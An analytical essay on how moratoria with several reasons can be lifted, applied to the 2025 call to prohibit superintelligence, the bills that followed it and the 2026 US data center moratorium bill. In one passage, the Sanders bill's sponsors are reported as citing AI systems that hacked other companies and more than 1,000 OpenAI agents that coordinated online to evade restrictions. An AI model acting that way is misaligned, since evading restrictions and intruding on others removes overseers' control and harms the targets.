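# When to Lift a Moratorium Imposed for Several Reasons at Once

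## What a moratorium is and how one can end

A moratorium is a halt to an activity, imposed with the intention of reviewing or ending the halt later. Governments have declared moratoria on debt collection, executions, whaling and new nuclear plants, and scientists have called for them in their own fields. Supporters often back the same text for different reasons. Some fear an accident, while others object to the cost or to who profits. This becomes a problem when somebody deals with one of the reasons and asks for the halt to end. The same problem now arises in AI, where the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks) cites lost jobs, lost liberties, national security and human extinction.

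### Moratorium, ban and license

In law, a moratorium is a suspension that lasts "until a future event or resolution of a matter", according to USLegal's *Moratorium Law and Legal Definition*. A state might stop executions, for example, until it has settled its doubts about the death penalty. Françoise Baylis of Dalhousie University, who joined a 2019 call for a halt to making genetically modified children, defines a moratorium more briefly as a "temporary prohibition" in the Hastings Center's *Why Avoid the "M-Word" in Human Genome Editing?* Baylis counts four scientists who signed an earlier summit statement on the subject and support a temporary prohibition but object to calling it a moratorium. One of them, David Baltimore, explained that people associate the word with very firm rules. Readers can therefore learn more from checking whether a text provides for an end than from its label.

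Legislators can repeal a permanent ban, but nobody has committed to reviewing it. Over time, a moratorium can become hard to distinguish from such a ban. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that a temporary halt on building around Lake Tahoe did not require compensation for landowners. The majority counted 32 months, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* (2002). The dissenting justices counted nearly six years, as the California Planning & Development Report noted. They put "moratorium" in quotation marks and thought the owners should be paid. A halt can become permanent this way without anybody deciding that it should. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2018), in *Moratoria and Innovation in the Reproductive Sciences*, complain that policymakers who feel threatened by new biology often impose a ban or a pause in haste,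 and so pass up oversight with a time limit.

Licensing is easier to confuse with a moratorium, because a licensing rule also forbids people to act without permission. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl 2016) places permits on a spectrum between exemptions, where nobody needs permission, and prohibitions, where nobody can get it. Under the strict sort of permit, an activity is "prohibited until permitted", and an agency studies each applicant's plans before approving or refusing them. During a moratorium, the agency cannot approve even the most careful company, and the halt ends for everyone or for a whole class of cases. A licensing rule can stay in force forever without stopping anyone who meets its standard, which is why lawmakers may choose to replace a moratorium with one.

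### Four ways out

An exit condition is something that must be true, or that someone must have done, before a moratorium ends. There are four kinds, and one text can combine several.

An outcome condition concerns the state of the world, such as a risk having fallen below a stated level. The clearest examples come from fisheries. In the early 1980s, striped bass on the US Atlantic coast were producing too few young. The states' joint fisheries commission tightened its rules in 1985, and several states, beginning with Maryland, stopped all landings of the fish. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Review of the Interstate Fishery Management Plan for Atlantic Striped Bass* (2025) describes the trigger the commission had written into its plan. The commission would relax its rules once the three-year average of an index of young fish in Maryland passed 8.0. The fish hatched in 1989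 raised the average above that level.

The commission then allowed a partial lifting, which ends a moratorium for some uses, places or sizes while keeping it for others. It let the states reopen their fisheries, but with measures meant to hold the harvest to 20% of its level in the 1970s. It raised the limit for the commercial harvest to 70% of that level after declaring the coastal stock recovered in 1995, and to 100% for nearly all the coastal states in 2003. A 2018 assessment then found the stock overfished again. Even a well-chosen number therefore describes conditions only at the time it is measured. The bass rules also had an advantage that few of the later cases share, because everyone was worried about the same thing and could count it.

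A process condition is met when a step is completed, such as a study, an audit or the passing of a law. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", a label for experiments that can make germs more harmful. The suspension was to last "at least until the completion of the policy" that the order called for (White House, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, 2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that officials had 120 days to revise or replace the existing policy. They took more than a year, and the new policy that the health department presented in July 2026 prohibited the funding, according to WBAP's *Trump Locks In Federal Funding Ban On Dangerous Gain-Of-Function Research* (2026). Meeting a process condition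 therefore means only that a decision is due, and that decision may be a ban.

A consent condition requires a named group, such as voters, a community or a society, to agree. The organizers of a 2015 summit on human gene editing called it irresponsible to edit embryos for clinical use until the safety issues were resolved and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. Safety data alone can't satisfy the consensus requirement, because the public may understand the risks and still refuse.

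An expiry date is the simplest of the four because the moratorium ends on that date unless someone renews it, without any condition being met or anyone having to act. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) recounts how Congress prohibited certain assault weapons for ten years in 1994, then let the prohibition lapse despite proposals to make it permanent. Most people remember that law as a ban, but in the terms used here it was closer to a moratorium.

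A condition may be necessary for lifting a moratorium without being sufficient, and drafters are often careless about which they mean. Baylis contrasts the 2015 summit's wording, under which embryo editing is irresponsible "unless and until" certain things hold, with a 2017 report from the US National Academies that treated it as permissible "provided that" certain things hold. Baylis's point is that the starting assumption changed from no to yes, but the two wordings also differ logically. Taken strictly, "unless and until" makes the conditions necessary and leaves open whether meeting them is enough, while "provided that" makes them enough. The words "at least until" in the gain-of-function order left the same question open. Under such wording, a developer who has met every listed condition may still have no right to proceed.

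### The default and the burden of proof

A moratorium's default rule determines whether it continues if nobody makes a decision. Gersen argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in their default, but that this difference is large because getting a legislature to act takes so much effort. Defenders of a moratorium have to secure a new decision if it lapses unless renewed, whereas its opponents have to do so if it stays until lifted.

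In the United States, a new statute ordinarily needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president. Suppose one house wants to end a moratorium while the other house and the president want to keep it. If the moratorium has no end date, it stays in force, because one house can't repeal a law alone. The same disagreement would let a moratorium with an end date expire, because one house can block renewal. Elbridge Gerry made a version of this argument in the First Congress, during a debate over whether an import tax should expire. He warned that without an end date, the president or a single house could block repeal, and Congress included an end date.

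The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton argued in the *Federalist Papers* that this limit would have the further benefit of forcing legislators to reconsider the army regularly and in public, with the opposition free to raise the alarm. Gersen is sympathetic but not fully persuaded, because legislators may pass a temporary measure more readily than a permanent one and may examine it less closely at renewal. Temporary measures can also become entrenched. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) traces a large public subsidy that began as a local fix for a passing problem and grew until it was exceedingly difficult to repeal.

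An end date also changes behavior before it arrives. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that AI developers who expect a limit to expire could spend the remaining time preparing to scale up, and that everyone with a stake in the outcome would know when to lobby. That seems right, and it applies well beyond AI. Whether this drawback outweighs Hamilton's benefit probably depends on how fast the suspended activity could restart.

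The side with the burden of proof must produce the evidence or lose the decision. The idea comes from the courtroom. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, distinguish it from the standard of proof, which is how sure a judge must be before accepting a claim. Whether the standard is near certainty or a bare likelihood, the judge must still decide which side loses if nobody brings any evidence.

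Hay and Spier would assign the burden of proof to whichever side makes the expected cost of evidence lower. In their model, the side with the burden presents evidence only when it is favorable, and the other side presents nothing. The expected cost is therefore the chance that the evidence favors the side with the burden, multiplied by that side's cost of presenting it. Their model is about lawsuits, but it could be applied to a moratorium, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a chemical has a 20% chance of being harmful. Its critics would have to spend $1 million to show harm, while its maker, who already has the laboratory records, could show safety for $100,000. Putting the burden on the critics has an expected cost of 0.2 × $1 million, or $200,000. Putting it on the maker has an expected cost of 0.8 × $100,000, or $80,000. The maker should therefore carry the burden, even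 though the chemical is probably safe.

The model assumes that both sides already know what the evidence shows, but with new technologies they often don't. It also leaves out the harm a wrong decision could do, so it treats a mistake about a noisy fan the same as a mistake about a reactor.

Governments assign the burden of proof differently for different goods. In the European Union, consumers must usually show that a product on sale is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*. The principle also lets officials respond to a possible danger before scientists can say how large it is. Officials may then require the producer to prove that a product is not dangerous, but only case by case.

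The default rule and the burden of proof usually favor the same side, and people tend to confuse them. But they can favor different sides. For example, a moratorium might expire next June unless its defenders win a vote to extend it, while the legislators holding that vote insist that industry provide the safety data.

### Four kinds of harm

The harms people cite for a moratorium differ in how well they can be measured and undone, which affects how the moratorium can end. Harm to jobs means lost work or wages. Statisticians can measure it reasonably well, but how much is too much is a question of values. A government can partly undo it with new work or money, although some workers never recover what they had.

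Harm to liberty means people losing freedom or control over their own lives, for example through constant surveillance. Researchers can count cameras and wrongful arrests, but they can't determine from those counts how much surveillance a free society should accept. A legislature can in principle restore a lost liberty, but by then the people who lost it may find it hard to demand it back.

Harm to security means that a country or its people become easier to attack. It is largely a matter of fact, but many of the facts are secret and depend on what rivals do. A moratorium can add to this harm if a rival ignores it and pulls ahead. Some damage to security can be repaired, but some, such as a lost war, may be permanent.

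Extinction means the death of all humans. Whether a technology would cause it is a factual question, but nobody can answer it from past cases, and nobody could correct a mistake that led to extinction. How much risk of extinction people should accept, and for what benefits, is again a question of values.

An unemployment rate could serve as an outcome condition, much as the index of young bass did. It is hard to imagine a comparable number for liberty, or a trial run for extinction. Finke names unemployment, military danger, catastrophic misuse and extinction among the reasons governments might limit AI, and observes that a good exit condition requires them to agree on both the limit and the reason for it. Governments can sign the same treaty without agreeing on the reason, and would then discover their disagreement when one of them proposed to leave.

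### A closed bridge

A bridge closure can have the same structure. A city council closes a bridge and gives three reasons in its resolution: the steel is weak, the traffic keeps the neighbors awake, and too many people have died in crashes on the approach road. If an engineer certifies two years later that the repaired steel is sound, should the bridge reopen?

Drivers will say that the council closed the bridge because it might fall down, and that this danger has passed. The neighbors will answer that they supported the closure so that they could sleep, and that a steel certificate is irrelevant to that. Parents whose children walk along the approach road will say that the crashes alone were reason enough. The resolution lists the reasons without saying whether each would have justified the closure alone or only all of them together, so it doesn't settle the matter. The engineer can't settle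 it either, because an engineer can test steel and measure noise but has no special standing to say how much noise a family should put up with.

Suppose the council now splits evenly. The bridge will reopen on the closure's expiry date if there is one, but will stay shut if the closure lasts until the council lifts it. In both cases, whether the bridge should have reopened remains unresolved.

The same four questions apply to moratoria involving whales, reactors, crops, embryos, cameras and AI. Which harms did people name when they asked for the moratorium? What did its text require before it could end? Who had to show what, and to whom? And what happened?

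## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for the prohibition to stay in place until there is a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be built "safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in". A preamble lists the signers' concerns, which include "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", losses of freedom and civil liberties, national security risks, and possible human extinction.

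Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opens by naming Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as supporters of the ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) adds the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, two evangelical leaders, Barack Obama's national security adviser and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

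The signatories had different reasons for signing. Russell said the proposal merely required adequate safety measures for a technology that might cause human extinction. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous. The actor Stephen Fry thought that people could not, by definition, understand or control such a power, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that would groom children and serve ads. If researchers learned to control superintelligence, that would address Russell's concern but only some of Moore's objections, and Fry would presumably doubt that they had succeeded.

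Signature counts vary. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 on the first day. The statement's site has shown 71,390, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected, while the Future of Life Institute gives 134,015 in a list of its open letters. The higher figure may be newer or include more partner petitions.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition without a date

Two and a half years earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with 31,810 signatures, had asked for a shorter halt that covered more systems. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter already combined several reasons for stopping, warning of propaganda, the automation of all jobs and the loss of control of civilization. Laboratories and outside experts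 were to spend the pause writing shared protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't stop.

In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff conceded that the governance measures they wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They hoped the six-month pause would at least get competing companies to coordinate. They also argued that six months was too short for foreign rivals to catch up, but that argument can't be used to defend a prohibition with no end date. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

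The 2023 letter would have stopped companies from training their next models, whereas the 2025 signers wanted to prohibit something nobody had yet built. The 2023 pause could have ended after six months if nobody extended it, but the 2025 prohibition would continue until both scientists and the public accepted the development of superintelligence. Under the wording "not lifted before", their acceptance is necessary but may not be sufficient.

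In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and signed the statement, places it between the 2023 pause letter and a milder text from May 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined others in signing the May text, which called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but didn't ask for any policy. Mowshowitz had refused to sign the pause letter and thinks it did lasting damage, because opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone worried about advanced AI.

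### What the poll measured

The institute released a poll alongside the statement and summarized the result as 64% agreement against 5% support for the status quo. The poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), surveyed 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description mentioned the enormous benefits proponents expect and the extreme risks critics fear.

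The firm then asked how such AI should be developed. Respondents could answer that nobody should ever develop it, that developers should first confirm "it can be controlled and made safe", that development should go through normal business processes, or that it should go as quickly as possible. The 64% combines the two most cautious answers. Thirty percent chose "never", a permanent ban, which leaves about 34% who would wait for confirmation of safety, roughly the statement's position. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) explains that the figure combines two answers, but the press announcement described the whole 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement.

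The 5% is an even weaker measure of support for the status quo, because it counts only people who want development "as quickly as possible". Including those content with normal business processes brings the total to 16%, and another 16% had no clear position. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, nevertheless claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

Respondents also rated possible reasons against development. Sixty-six percent thought that AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, 66% thought the same of human extinction, and 65% of power concentrating in whoever creates the technology. For "expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals, 61% thought mass unemployment was a good reason not to build it, and 61% thought the same of military surveillance and automated weapons. These figures are too close together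 to show which harm a government should fix first to win people over. Because respondents rated each reason separately, the poll also can't show how many would still object if only one of the harms remained.

### Which harm each condition covers

Neither exit condition mentions jobs, liberty, security or extinction, so readers have to work out which condition deals with which harm. Extinction is the easiest to match, because scientists who agreed that people would build superintelligence safely and controllably would have to believe that it was very unlikely to kill everyone.

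The call only partly covers security, because "controllably" doesn't specify who has control. A hostile government with a perfectly obedient superintelligence would meet the technical standard while putting its neighbors in more danger. Bengio seems to want more than obedience, and in a comment for the launch called for systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use". (Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend.) If that is what "safely" means, scientists would also have to rule out military misuse.

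A superintelligence would by definition outdo people at nearly all mental work, so it would threaten their jobs. Making it safe wouldn't reduce that threat and might increase it, since employers would be more willing to use a system they trusted. Much the same is true of the threat to liberty, because a government that wanted to watch all its citizens would prefer a system that reliably followed orders.

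On the ordinary reading, concerns about jobs and liberty affect the decision only through public buy-in. That gives worried workers a say, but it doesn't require anyone to produce an employment plan or a surveillance law. The public might also agree to lift the prohibition while the harm remained, perhaps in exchange for new medicines. In the institute's poll, 67% thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build superhuman AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, remembers hearing at the company that it needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most tasks). Buy-in won through a company's advertising might still satisfy the statement's wording.

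One could instead read "safely" broadly, so that a superintelligence that left most people without work or privacy wouldn't count as safe. Scientific consensus would then have to cover all four harms, which would require AI researchers to decide how much unemployment or surveillance a society should accept. But they have no more standing to decide that than the engineer at the closed bridge had to set a noise limit. The narrow reading also fits the text better, since "safely" appears next to "controllably".

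The institute's allies had a chance to close this gap in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation. The declaration, republished in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, opens with a warning that machines will replace people in most jobs. Yet its clause on superintelligence repeats the same two exit conditions and adds none about the fate of workers.

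### Whose consensus, and on what

The declaration changed one word of the 2025 statement. Its endorsers want scientists to agree that superintelligence "can be done" safely, rather than that it "will be done" safely. Computer scientists could in principle settle the weaker version by agreeing that some careful team had a sound method. The stronger version is a forecast of how real companies and governments will behave under pressure, so settling it would also call for people who study accidents, espionage and regulation.

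People also disagree about who should count as a scientist. Researchers at AI companies know the systems best, but they are judging their employers' main product. When the institute polled Americans on who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organizations came first, with national regulators close behind and technology companies fourth.

Somebody also has to choose the question and the share of researchers who must agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 researchers put the chance that a proposed system would escape human control at 1%, and the other 100 put it at 50%. Then 90% agree that the chance is small, but the average estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. Which figure matters depends on whether the dissenters know something the others don't, and a survey alone can't reveal that. Even the 900 might disagree about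 whether 1% is safe, which is a question of values.

A workable test would therefore specify, before anyone voted, the group of experts, the system under discussion, the outcome they were estimating, the highest acceptable risk and the share who must agree. It would probably also need to give dissenters a public hearing. The signers specified none of this, and they disagree about the standard. Mowshowitz asks for a risk that is very low but "not zero", and doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. Another participant in the debate, whom Mowshowitz identifies only as Simeon, thinks developers can prove safety before building.

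Consensus on safety is a long way off by any such test. The signers include the two most cited scientists of all time, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the May 2023 text. A consensus is hard to call broad if people of that standing reject it. There is disagreement within the companies as well. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes two employees who endorsed a legal ban in September 2026, though their companies are still building more capable systems. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go either "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path.

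None of this shows what share of AI researchers hold which view. People who disagree with an open letter usually sign nothing, so signatures can show that serious dissent exists but not how common it is. That may be enough to keep a moratorium, because its defenders only have to show that there is no consensus, while anyone who wanted to lift it would need the proper survey.

### What would count as buy-in

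Public buy-in resembles the "broad societal consensus" that the organizers of the 2015 gene editing summit demanded, and in both cases nobody has said how the public is to give its answer. A poll is the cheapest method, and the institute has used one to argue that buy-in is missing today. But results depend heavily on the question. The share of Americans who object to superhuman AI in the institute's poll is far larger than the share who view AI in general negatively. An April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll, which the institute cites, found that 44% thought AI would do more harm than good and 38% thought the opposite. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) also found mixed views about what AI will bring.

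Among respondents who scored well on the institute's quiz about what AI can already do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored badly. This counts against the assumption that opposition comes from ignorance, and an educational campaign might move the public further from buy-in.

A referendum would be more formal and would give people time to hear both sides, but few countries hold national referendums on technology. An act of a legislature would be the easiest to recognize and enforce, but the outcome would depend on who controls the legislature, and elected politicians' views can differ widely from those in polls. The US Congress has passed little AI regulation, even though 73% of respondents to the institute's poll wanted slow, heavily regulated development.

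It is harder to decide which countries must agree before the prohibition is lifted. The institute polled only Americans, but a superintelligence built in the United States could put people out of work or kill them in other countries. Requiring every country to agree would let one government keep the prohibition in place forever, while requiring only the developer's own country to agree would give most of the people at risk no say. Drafters could require the agreement of a majority of the world's population, or of a group of governments that includes the main AI powers, but these options imply different views of who is entitled to consent.

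### Objections and replies

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, called the statement counterproductive and silly. In Mowshowitz's account, Ball argued that it is pleasant to sign only because it doesn't say how the prohibition would work. To stop everyone from building superintelligence, he argued, governments would need a global body with essentially unchecked power, which might be worse than the danger. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

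The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people often need to establish a shared goal before anyone can usefully draft a plan, and asked why even Ball's version of the plan would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark compared the statement to early demands to ban child labor, made without first defining "child" or "labor". Ball answered that child labor laws are far easier to carry out. The defenders are right that a public statement needn't be a statute, but their reply applies better to starting a prohibition than to ending one. Companies could follow a loosely defined ban while none of them was close to violating it, but once a developer applied to proceed, someone would have to rule on whether consensus existed.

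The definition has already drifted. The statement covers AI that can "significantly outperform" all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but its press announcement refers to "most" tasks. A system could meet the announcement's definition years before it met the statement's.

Ball also objected to the conditions for lifting the ban. Ball told Alexander that a simple "we shouldn't do this ever" would have passed without comment, but that "until proven safe" was troubling because it was unclear how existing research could continue in practice. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the organizers added the conditions as a compromise to win over people like Ball. A reader of Mowshowitz's blog asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions. On this view, the conditions make a seemingly temporary ban permanent.

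The statement is a moratorium in the sense used here, with a default that favors keeping it. Russell denies that it is a ban, or "even a moratorium in the usual sense", and compares it to an ordinary safety requirement. But a safety requirement lets a developer proceed after meeting a published standard, as under the permits that Biber and Ruhl describe, and the statement has no such standard. A better reply to the reader's history is that few earlier technologies had leading inventors who warned that the technology might kill everyone. Those warnings justify a demanding test, but not one that nobody knows how to pass.

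Mowshowitz also argued in October 2025 that a reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development for the next few years if skeptics were right that superintelligence was far away. This was a fair point against Krishnan, who expected no such system soon. But it doesn't apply to the laws that politicians proposed in 2026, which would immediately stop work on the most advanced models.

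Requiring consensus also gives a determined minority of scientists a veto, since they could prevent agreement from ever being broad. Because the statement joins its conditions with "and", a hostile public could also block a system that every expert thought safe. The organizers largely intend this. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained at the launch that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". If the worst outcome is extinction, a wrongful delay is far easier to repair than a wrongful approval. The same veto also covers jobs, where that argument is weakest because governments could experiment and correct course.

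Critics add that a rival country could build superintelligence in secret while others waited. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the call, replied that no country "wins" by building something it can't control. His argument holds only while the control problem is unsolved. Once a country believed it had solved the problem, it would have a reason to leave the moratorium before others agreed that the problem was solved.

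### Attempts to turn the statement into law

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay work if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and argue that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. They also cite AI systems that hacked into other companies, and more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet and coordinated to evade restrictions, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover. These incidents are good evidence that voluntary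 limits are unreliable, but they are less useful for deciding when a legal limit should end.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describes a bill that, unlike the statement, would prohibit superintelligence permanently, with no test of scientific consensus or public buy-in. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and future supporters of the technology would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law. The bill would separately pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, which is a process condition. After that, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would submit their plans before development and need approval before release. The department could therefore replace the pause with licensing without considering whether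 jobs or civil liberties were any safer.

The bill's definition is also much broader than the statement's. It covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the plan, OpenAI released its Astra model, and company president Greg Brockman suggested it might already qualify as artificial general intelligence. A permanent ban with that wording might apply to products already on sale, which few of the 2025 signers had asked for.

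The proposal has divided people who share its concerns. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". President Trump, who rejects what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, regards superintelligence as a race the United States must win. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a narrower bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Khanna's bill again replaces consensus and consent with a condition that officials can meet.

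In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on September 8, 2026. More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to seek an international agreement (Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They called superintelligence a "national and international security threat". The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. In *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI, the campaign group that published the lawmakers' letter, bases its own case almost entirely on the risk of extinction. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, argued that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot (Miotti (2026), *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

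Campaigners who rely on one harm make it easier to define when the moratorium should end, because a government would need to show only that the risk of extinction or attack had fallen far enough. But they also drop the concerns that gave workers and civil libertarians a stake in the original text. Sen. Bernie Sanders has kept the wider coalition together in another bill, his office's *AI Data Center Moratorium*, which quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement but would halt data center construction.

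## Data center moratoria in the United States in 2026

Data centers are buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. The movement to stop their construction began in towns and counties, before Sanders proposed a federal moratorium. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) reports that more than 100 communities had adopted moratoria and 12 states were considering them by March 2026, when Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill. People who oppose a data center near their homes usually complain about power bills, water and noise. The bill's sponsors added lost jobs, lost privacy and the future of humanity, so they needed conditions for lifting the moratorium that addressed all of these concerns.

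### What Congress would have to pass

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, would ban building or upgrading AI data centers from the day it became law, including work already under way. The ban would cover any site where a company develops or runs AI models at scale. It would also cover any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average use of 16,000 American homes, if it has the dense power supply or liquid cooling common in AI computing.

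Under Section 3(b), the moratorium ends only if Congress enacts one or more laws that "ensure" a list of results, and one of those laws expressly ends the moratorium. Because the bill joins the results with "and", it follows an all-conditions rule, under which a moratorium stays until every listed condition holds. A law that dealt with dangerous AI but left out union jobs would not be enough.

One condition is that the federal government review and approve AI products before their release. Officials would have to ensure that the products are "safe and effective", a phrase familiar from drug regulation, and that they don't threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy and civil rights, or the future of humanity. This is a licensing rule for AI, and the bill would use a moratorium on data center construction to obtain it. It is also the only condition that deals with extinction,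 but a company could still train a dangerous system and use it in its own laboratory for months without review, because it hadn't released anything. None of the conditions mentions national security, although the 2025 superintelligence statement does.

Another condition is that workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, through policies "to prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence" and through sharing the companies' wealth with the American people. The findings at the start of the bill quote a prediction by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. They also cite reported plans at Amazon to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. But the condition doesn't set an acceptable level of displacement, so a small retraining program and a law against layoffs would both count as policies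 to prevent it. Nor does it set how much wealth the companies must share.

The remaining conditions concern data centers built or upgraded after the moratorium. Such a data center must not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, and it must receive no government subsidy. It must create union jobs with strong labor standards, including prevailing wages and registered apprenticeships. The communities it would affect must have the power to approve or reject it.

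The last of these is an unusual consent condition, because Congress could lift the national moratorium without any community's agreement. Each community would decide about its own data center afterward. A town could keep data centers out forever, but it couldn't allow one until Congress had settled everything else.

Read literally, the environmental condition would be hard for any large building to meet. The condition on bills is easier to test, but the two sides could measure different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million households share $100 million a year in grid costs, or $100 each. A new data center needs $30 million a year of new equipment and pays $40 million toward the grid. The households now owe $90 million, or $10 less each. But the data center also raises the price of power in the region, which adds $25 to each household's bill. The developer could truthfully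 claim to have cut what families pay for the grid, even though each family pays $15 more overall. Congress would have to decide which costs to count.

The moratorium can end once Congress passes laws that ensure the listed results, even if none of those results has happened yet. Nobody can know on the day a law passes whether it will work. The sponsors had little choice about this for the data centers themselves, since nobody can measure the effects of buildings that the moratorium forbids. For jobs, however, they could have required two years of employment figures, for example, much as the Atlantic fisheries commission waited for its index of young bass to recover. Under the bill as written, construction could resume the same day Congress passes a jobs law.

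While the moratorium is in force, the bill would have the Secretary of Energy publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and number of jobs. The Secretary could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. But the bill doesn't tie lifting the moratorium to these reports, and they wouldn't cover the safety of AI products or the jobs that AI eliminates elsewhere.

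Congress itself would decide whether it had enacted the protections on the list. The one clear use of requiring a law to expressly end the moratorium is to stop developers from arguing in court that existing laws together already provide those protections. The requirement can't stop Congress from ignoring the list, because one Congress can't bind the next, and a later one could repeal the whole act without enacting any of the protections. The list would still give voters a standard for judging a repeal, which may be the sponsors' main aim.

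### Halting buildings to control software

The bill would stop data center construction, but several of the harms its sponsors cite come from AI that companies have already released. When Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill, she pointed to the immigration agency ICE's use of AI to watch Americans, sexually explicit deepfakes of women and children, and higher electric bills. A halt on construction would help fairly directly with electricity costs but would do little about surveillance and deepfakes, because existing data centers could continue to support both.

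The sponsors say the halt would slow AI development enough "to give democracy a chance to catch up". The argument has some merit. Companies need ever more computing power to train larger models and serve more customers, so they would have to ration what they had. A halt would also give them a reason to want AI legislation, whereas today they can keep building while Congress does nothing. But they might find it cheaper to lobby for repeal than to accept the laws on the list. Researchers could also keep finding better training methods for the machines they already had, so the risk of extinction might keep rising throughout the moratorium.

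The mismatch also complicates lifting the moratorium. A developer who offered to generate clean power on site, hire union labor and put the project to a local vote would still have to wait for Congress to regulate AI products that other companies make. Defenders of the bill can reply that a data center matters because of what people run in it. That is a good reason to regulate the data center's customers, but a weaker one for making the developer's project depend on a national jobs policy.

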